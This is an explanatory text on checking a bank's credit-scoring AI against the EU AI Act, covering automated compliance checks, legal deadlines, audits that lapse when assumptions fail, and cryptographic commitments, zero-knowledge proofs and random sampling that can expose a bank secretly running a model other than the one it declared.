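The answers on the project card make the system high-risk, so the program checks both data cards. The bank examined its own records, but the seller of the other dataset answered "no", so the program reports that the whole system does not comply. The bank could have found this by reading the cards, but the program can repeat the check instantly whenever the bank considers a different dataset. If the bank turned the same system into a fraud detector, changing one answer on the project card would remove the requirement.

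The result is only as reliable as the answers. A seller can truthfully answer "yes" after one hasty test for bias, or lie after running none. The algorithm also has to turn vague legal terms into yes-or-no questions. For example, the Act requires training data to be "sufficiently representative", and a court may disagree with the answer entered.

The duties on logs, accuracy and foreseeable risks show how much the difficulty varies:

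| Duty for high-risk systems | What a program can check | What needs judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Record events automatically throughout the system's life, and keep the logs for at least six months | Whether the logs exist, go back far enough and have no gaps | Whether the recorded events would reveal a dangerous malfunction |
| State the level of accuracy, and how the developer measured it, in the instructions for use | Whether the figure is there and matches the test results | Whether that accuracy is appropriate for the purpose |
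| Identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse | Whether each listed risk has a countermeasure | Whether the list leaves out a risk that the developer should have foreseen |

A bank that lists two risks with two countermeasures will pass the automatic check in the last row, even if it has overlooked the obvious danger that staff will stop reading applications and accept every score.

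Legal deadlines can change, so a compliance program should load them from the current legal text and record which version it used. Under the original timetable of the EU AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, the rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring were to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as lifts, from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. If a deadline moves, a program with the old date written into its code can give the wrong answer even though the product has not changed.

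### Whether the file describes the system in use

A bank could have a flawless safety case and a full set of cards for one model while a different model decides on loans. The cause could be fraud, or the developer may have updated the model and forgotten to update the paperwork. For most high-risk uses on the Act's list, including credit scoring, the developer carries out the official assessment with no outside body involved.

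Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that an audit of an AI company can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them fails, much as the monitor in the taxiing system aborts a run. Programs would watch for changes in a model's behaviour and settings, while people would periodically review matters that change more slowly, such as management. They define four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

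Cryptography could remove some of the need for trust. In a *cryptographic commitment*, the bank combines its model with a secret random number and publishes a short fingerprint computed from both. Nobody can work out the model from the fingerprint, and the bank cannot later find a different model that produces the same one. An auditor who tests the committed model can refer to it by its fingerprint. However, a fingerprint alone does not show which model is running on the bank's computers, because the bank could publish the old fingerprint and run a different model.

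A *zero-knowledge proof* can close this gap. It convinces somebody that a statement is true without revealing why. Suppose Anna has a red ball and a green ball that are otherwise identical, and she wants to convince a colour-blind friend that their colours differ. The friend holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, decides at random whether to swap them, and shows them again. Anna says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, her friend can be confident that the colours differ, but he still doesn't know which ball is red. For a model, the statement might be "the committed model gives this applicant a 0.70 probability of repayment". The proof is a file that anyone can check with a program, and it does not reveal the model's weights.

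Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024) extended this to training in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*. The developer commits to the data and the weights, and proves that training on that data produced those weights. An auditor can ask a question about either, such as whether the training data include a particular copyrighted work, and receive the answer with a proof that the developer computed it correctly. The researchers demonstrated audits for copyright, censorship and how a model's output changes when its input does, using image classifiers and simple recommender systems. The design of the network had to be public.

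Large language models take much longer to audit this way. *zkLLM* (Sun, Li and Zhang, 2024) needed up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, although the proof was less than 200 kilobytes. At 15 minutes each, proving 10,000 answers one after another would take more than three months.

An auditor can check a random sample of answers instead of demanding a proof for every one. Suppose the bank has secretly used a different model for 1% of its decisions, and the auditor picks 300 decision letters at random and demands a proof for each. The chance that all 300 came from the committed model is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the auditor would expose the substitution about 95% of the time. At 15 minutes each, 300 proofs would take 75 hours, but they should take less time for a lending model, which is usually far smaller than a language model. The method works only if the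 bank published its commitment before making the decisions and could not predict which letters the auditor would choose.

A valid proof shows that the committed model produced the decision from the stated inputs. The proof would still be valid if the bank had entered the wrong income for an applicant, so the auditor would also have to compare the inputs with the applicants' documents.
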